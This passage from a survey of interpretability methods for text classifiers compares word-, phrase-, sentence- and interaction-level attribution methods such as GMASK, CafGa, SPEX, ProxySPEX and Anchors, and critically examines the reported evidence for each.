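| | Quora | **0.142** | 0.140 | 0.137 | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| | QQP | 0.095 | 0.087 | **0.104** | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| | MRPC | 0.091 | 0.064 | **0.109** | 0.035 | 0.064 |
| BERT | Inference | **0.319** | 0.292 | 0.282 | 0.310 | 0.221 |
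| | Quora | **0.309** | 0.232 | 0.199 | 0.119 | 0.153 |
| | QQP | **0.181** | 0.139 | 0.144 | 0.134 | 0.110 |
| | MRPC | **0.200** | 0.130 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

GMASK scores highest in six of the eight comparisons. Its clearest lead is with BERT on Quora, where it scores 0.309, against 0.232 for IMASK and 0.153 for LIME. With the decomposable attention model, it scores below IBA on QQP and MRPC. Three of its six leads are smaller than 0.01, and the table doesn't include margins of error.

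GMASK's wins over IMASK don't show that grouping words caused the improvement. GMASK ranks only the ten words that IMASK has picked, and the test deletes ten words. By the last deletion, both methods have removed the same words, unless separate runs of IMASK picked different ones. GMASK's advantage on this test therefore comes from putting these words in a better order. It also does far more computing, taking about 44 seconds per Quora example for BERT, compared with 0.7 for IMASK and 14 for LIME. Running the same training with every word in its own group would show how much of the gain comes from the grouping.

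GMASK did well on two further tests. BERT kept its original label about 80% of the time when given only GMASK's top four words, except on MRPC, where the sentences are longer. The second test deletes words once from most to least important and once in reverse, then measures the gap between the two resulting curves. GMASK came first in all eight comparisons on this test.

Such tests may favour methods trained on masked inputs. This concern applies most directly to the test that keeps only the top words, because GMASK's loss rewards almost the same thing. Input marginalisation had a similar advantage when the test filled gaps the way the method did. The concern can't explain why GMASK beats LIME and IMASK, because they also learn from texts with missing words. It matters more for comparisons with methods that don't use such texts.

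AOPC also handles redundancy badly. In the review with "terrible", "awful" and "slow", the output rises by 4 if either or both of the first two words are present, and by 3 if "slow" is present. Deleting "slow" first and then the other two leaves the output 3, 3 and 7 below its original value of 7 after each deletion, a total of 13. Deleting "terrible" and "awful" first leaves it 0, 4 and 7 below, a total of 11. Measured on this output, AOPC would therefore give a lower score to a method that recognised the redundant pair and ranked it first, although those two words together matter more than "slow".

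As mentioned earlier, none of these tests involved people.

### Phrases and hierarchies

Other methods score phrases directly and report those scores without converting them back into word scores. Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced an early one, contextual decomposition, in 2018. It breaks down a network's internal computation to give a phrase such as "not bad" its own score. Later versions build a tree by combining words into larger and larger phrases and scoring each one.

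*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how this line of work developed. The early methods need access to the inside of the network, which many users of commercial models don't have. A later method by Chen, Zheng and Ji needs only the model's outputs. It repeatedly splits the text into smaller pieces and scores each one. Because each piece consists of neighbouring words, the method can't group "guitar" in the premise with "banjo" in the hypothesis. Ju and colleagues removed that restriction in 2023, but both methods are too slow for long texts.

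MExGen, a method for long texts, scores large units such as paragraphs first and then divides only the highest-scoring one into smaller units. This saves many runs, but as Boyle and colleagues point out, it can miss important words elsewhere. This is more likely when the text repeats evidence. If two paragraphs contain the same evidence for a label, each may score low because the other can replace it, and MExGen may then never divide either one.

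### Whole sentences

The simplest unit larger than a word is the sentence. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *Sentence-Based Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, argue that removing whole sentences also leaves more natural text than removing individual words. From each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, they removed either one sentence or the same number of random words. They measured how far this shifted the distribution of BERT's embeddings from that of the original passages. The distance was 4.1 after removing sentences and 8.6 after removing words.

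Scoring sentences instead of words also reduces the number of combinations. The passages in one collection averaged 138 words in 5.1 sentences, which gives about 3 × 10⁴¹ subsets of words but only about 34 subsets of sentences. On a benchmark for identifying which sentence mattered, the researchers' method scored 88.6 out of 100 using ten shortened texts per explanation. LIME scored 37.7 with ten texts and 58.0 with 100.

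That comparison puts LIME at a disadvantage. Ten runs are too few to determine the more than one hundred word coefficients, and LIME's standard software uses 5,000 runs. The benchmark also requires choosing a sentence, so LIME's word scores had to be added up for a purpose they weren't designed for. Rychener and colleagues found the sentence explanations easier to understand, but they relied on their own judgment.

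*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) tested whether sentence scores are more stable than token scores. The researchers trained two BERT classifiers that differed only in their random starting values, scored the same film reviews with both, and compared the top quarter of sentences and of tokens. The two classifiers had identical sets of top sentences for 53% of the reviews, but never identical sets of top tokens. Sentences did better in eight of twelve combinations of model and dataset, but tokens did better in all four that used Wikipedia articles.

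They also compared a trained classifier with one whose later layers had random weights. The two classifiers' top sentences had no overlap in 49% of reviews, compared with 8% for top tokens, which the researchers count in favour of sentences. But two pairs of sentences chosen at random from an eight-sentence review have no sentence in common 54% of the time, so part of the apparent advantage may come from having fewer units to rank.

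Zafar and colleagues also asked people to label texts shown with no highlights, with highlighted tokens or with highlighted sentences. People had to give each text's true label, not predict the classifier's answer.

| Texts | No highlights | Tokens | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Wikipedia articles (promotional or neutral) | 62% | 61% | 65% |

The paper says that sentences were significantly better than tokens. However, its tests give p = 0.03 for the reviews and p = 0.10 for the articles, and neither meets its threshold of 0.017, which is adjusted for multiple comparisons. For film reviews, people did best without any highlights.

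Sentence scores don't show which word mattered. A score for "The acting was good but the plot was terrible" doesn't show whether the classifier responded to "good", "terrible" or "but". But the score does include every interaction inside the sentence, so "not bad" gets credit as a whole, and two synonyms in one sentence no longer split their credit. If "terrible" and "awful" are in different sentences, though, each sentence can have a deletion score of 0, just as single words can. Sentence scores would be almost useless for the guitar pair because each text is a single sentence.

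### Units that the user chooses

CafGa, the tool by Boyle and colleagues, lets users decide what to score. They can start with sentences, separate out the phrases that interest them, and have the tool estimate Shapley values for the new units. In one example, a language model decides whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The two highest-scoring sentences contain the facts that the restaurant serves only steak tartare and that the customer won't eat raw meat. A user then separates out phrases such as "signature and only dish", which also score high. The tool's measure of fidelity, based on a deletion curve, rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

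Ten people used the tool to make explanations. Four people who work with AI then compared these with explanations from MExGen and from PartitionSHAP, another automatic method. They chose the human-made explanation as most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%.

With so few raters, this is weak evidence, and it mainly concerns plausibility. People choose phrases that make sense to them, so other people will probably find the result sensible too. A user who never suspects "man" won't give it a unit of its own. The tool guards against this by showing how fast the prediction changes as the top units are removed. It plots the change against the share of words removed, because plotting it against the number of units would favour large units.

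### The cost of scoring every pair

Scoring every combination of words would avoid having to choose the units in advance. A text of n words has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets, so a 200-word text has 19,900 pairs and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ subsets.

Scoring every pair of words takes fairly few runs for a short text if one only wants the interactions in the full text, though Chen and colleagues reject it as too slow. The four runs for one pair overlap with those for others, so the whole calculation needs one run with nothing missing, one for each missing word and one for each missing pair. The fifteen words of the guitar pair need 1 + 15 + 105 = 121 runs, while GMASK samples between 100 and 1,000 masked texts. Scoring every pair in a text of 200 words would take 20,101 runs.

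The larger cost comes from averaging over other contexts, because an interaction can change when other words are missing. The Shapley–Taylor index, the one by Dhamdhere and colleagues that gave a score of 1/3 in an earlier example, does this for each pair:

interaction of i and j = sum over sets S without i and j of 2/[d × C(d − 1, |S|)] × [f(S with both) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S)]

For a text of d words, an exact calculation needs all 2ᵈ outputs. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit for such indices at about 20 words or other units.

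The weights favour small sets. In a text of fifteen words, the case where all the other words are missing has a weight of 2/15, or 13%, while the case where they are all present has a weight of less than 1%. The score for "guitar" and "banjo" would therefore depend mostly on heavily shortened texts, whose outputs may be a poor guide to how the classifier classifies a normal sentence.

### Sparse interactions in long texts

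SPEX, the method by Kang and colleagues, avoids listing all the combinations. It describes the classifier's outputs with a Fourier transform, which assigns one coefficient to each subset of words. The coefficients for the earlier "not bad" classifier are as follows.

| Subset | Coefficient | Share of the variation in the output |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | (average output) |
| not | −1 | 31% |
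| bad | 0 | 0% |
| not, bad | 1.5 | 69% |

The 31% is the share that the best additive formula could explain, and the coefficient for the pair accounts for the rest.

A text of n words has 2ⁿ coefficients, so the transform alone saves nothing. SPEX becomes feasible by assuming that the outputs are sparse and low-degree. This means that almost all coefficients are close to zero, and that the large ones involve only a few words each, usually fewer than five. The method then works in three steps:

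1. Choose which words to hide so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins and the outputs reveal the total of each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large one.
2. Repeat with shifted patterns of hidden words. Each shift keeps or flips the sign of a coefficient, depending on which words it involves, so the sequence of signs identifies those words. An error-correcting code, of the kind used in telecommunications, makes this work even when small coefficients add noise.
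3. Use the interactions already found to separate the bins that contain several, and repeat.

This takes roughly 20,000 runs for a text of 100 words, even though such a text has about 75 million sets of five words, not counting sets of other sizes. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail if the outputs aren't sparse.

In one demonstration, researchers changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, then asked GPT-4o mini whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. It wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values showed that both occurrences of "trolley" pushed it towards the wrong answer. SPEX found a negative interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that this combination led the model to draw on the original problem. The interaction fits that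 explanation better than four separate scores would, but testing the same scene in different words would give stronger evidence.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that a large interaction usually comes with large coefficients for its subsets. They found this pattern in 20 examples each from film reviews and image captions. When they removed one word or image patch at a time from the largest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting subsets were also among the largest. Their method fits a set of decision trees, which are good at learning such patterns, to the outputs for randomly masked texts and then reads the interactions from the trees.

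The assumption holds in many simple cases. When a classifier needs both of two words, or when either is enough, each word's coefficient is as large as the pair's. The assumption fails when the output depends only on whether exactly one of the two words is present, because each word's coefficient is then 0.

On average, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than an additive formula fitted to the same kind of inputs. The additive formula is a fairer comparison than Shapley values, which aren't fitted to predict outputs for randomly masked inputs. Butler and colleagues cite results in which Shapley values did worse on this test than always guessing the average output.

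### Reading a list of interactions

About 200 coefficients were enough to describe the film reviews and image captions well. A computer can easily handle that many, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand can be slow. The list can also make a simple rule look complicated. Suppose any one of four synonyms raises the output by 4 and further ones add nothing. The Fourier transform represents this rule as 15 coefficients of equal size, one for every combination of the synonyms. A person would find "any of these four words is enough" much easier to understand.

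Arora and colleagues found that even exact scores for single words didn't noticeably help people predict an additive classifier's output, so a longer list is unlikely to help by itself. But a program can use the list to estimate how the output would change if particular words were missing. Butler and colleagues use theirs to find the words whose joint removal should change the output most. A user could ask about "not" and "bad" and get one answer instead of 200 numbers. None of these researchers tested whether people benefit from using a list this way.

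Another option is to keep the word scores and show how much of each one comes from the other words in the text. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) first compute the score a word gets when it is the only one in the text. They then use Shapley values to divide the rest of its score in the full text among the other words.

In "not bad", the Shapley value of "bad" is 0. On its own, "bad" scores −3, so the presence of "not" must contribute +3. "The" also scores 0, but its score consists of 0 from itself and 0 from other words. The split therefore separates a word that never matters from one whose effects cancel out. It also distinguishes the three two-word models in which every word has a Shapley value of 2:

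| Model | Score alone | Contribution of the other word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words needed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Each word adds 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Either word is enough | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The same procedure works with other scoring methods, including gradients and relevance propagation, provided they can score masked texts. The contributions can then differ by direction. For example, "not" can change the score of "bad" more than "bad" changes the score of "not".

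The evidence for language models is still limited. Baniecki and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3 and checked how often it found word pairs that people had marked as interacting, such as negations. They call this a qualitative showcase of a few prompts and say that a proper comparison would also need tests of faithfulness. They also say that showing interactions inevitably makes an explanation harder to understand.

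### Sets of words that are enough

*Anchors*, by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a prediction with a rule instead of scores. The method searches for a small set of words such that, as long as they stay in the text, the classifier should nearly always give the same answer when other words change. If several sets qualify, it selects the one that applies to the most texts.

The "not bad" classifier shows how this differs from LIME. Two of its four texts contain "not", and only one of those is positive, so "not" alone predicts the label half the time. The same is true of "bad". The label is always positive when both words appear, so the rule has to include both. The equally weighted linear fit, a simpler relative of LIME, gives "bad" a score of 0. In the paper's own example, the rules are "not" and "bad" for a positive label, and "not" and "good" for a negative one.

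Rules work less well for redundant words. Suppose the classifier for the bad review answers "negative" whenever its output is above 3.5. Either "terrible" or "awful" is then enough on its own. The method returns only one of them, so a reader may think the other doesn't matter, as with a learned mask. Zafar and colleagues also suspect that such short rules may not explain enough about long texts.

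### Tokens, pairs and spans compared

Most of these methods have been tested only against others of the same kind. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* compares three formats directly: single tokens, pairs of tokens with one from each part of the input, and pairs of spans, such as "an electric guitar" with "banjo". It tests them with BERT and BART, another language model, on the inference data and a fact-checking task. For each format, it tries versions based on Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, making twelve cases in all.

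To find the spans, they treated the tokens as points in a network and used the pair scores as the strength of the links. A standard algorithm then grouped strongly linked tokens into clusters, and neighbouring tokens in a cluster became a span. Each pair of spans got the average score of the token pairs inside it.

The tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. When the researchers removed the top-ranked words and counted changed predictions, single tokens did best in seven cases, token pairs in five and spans in none. When they kept only the top-ranked words, spans did best in seven cases and single tokens in three. Every format had the same token limit, which puts spans at a disadvantage in the removal test because words like "an" take up part of their limit. The same words may help in the second test, where the classifier must predict from the kept words alone.

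Spans and token pairs agreed better with human annotations than single tokens did, but the margins over chance were often small. For BERT on the inference data, spans scored 75.6 to 78.3 out of 100 for picking the right tokens, while random spans scored 77.0. For picking the right combinations, the best spans scored 57.4 against 33.8 for random ones, but spans based on Shapley values scored only 30.2. Finding the words people consider important is therefore easier than linking them as people do.

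In the simulatability test described earlier, in which a second model imitates the first, spans helped most in nine of the twelve cases, by the paper's count. They improved the imitation by up to 7.9 points, but single tokens improved it by 8.3 in that same case. The results also depended on how the explanation was presented. For BERT, spans helped most in five of six cases when symbols marked the words inside the text, but in only two of six when the explanation came after the text.

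The last measure, complexity, is the entropy of the scores. It is low when a few units have most of the total and high when all have similar scores. Spans and single tokens had similar complexity, and token pairs were usually more complex. The researchers take this as a sign that spans may be easier to understand than token pairs. But the measure uses only the scores, so an explanation that put nearly all of its weight on one meaningless pair would count as very simple.
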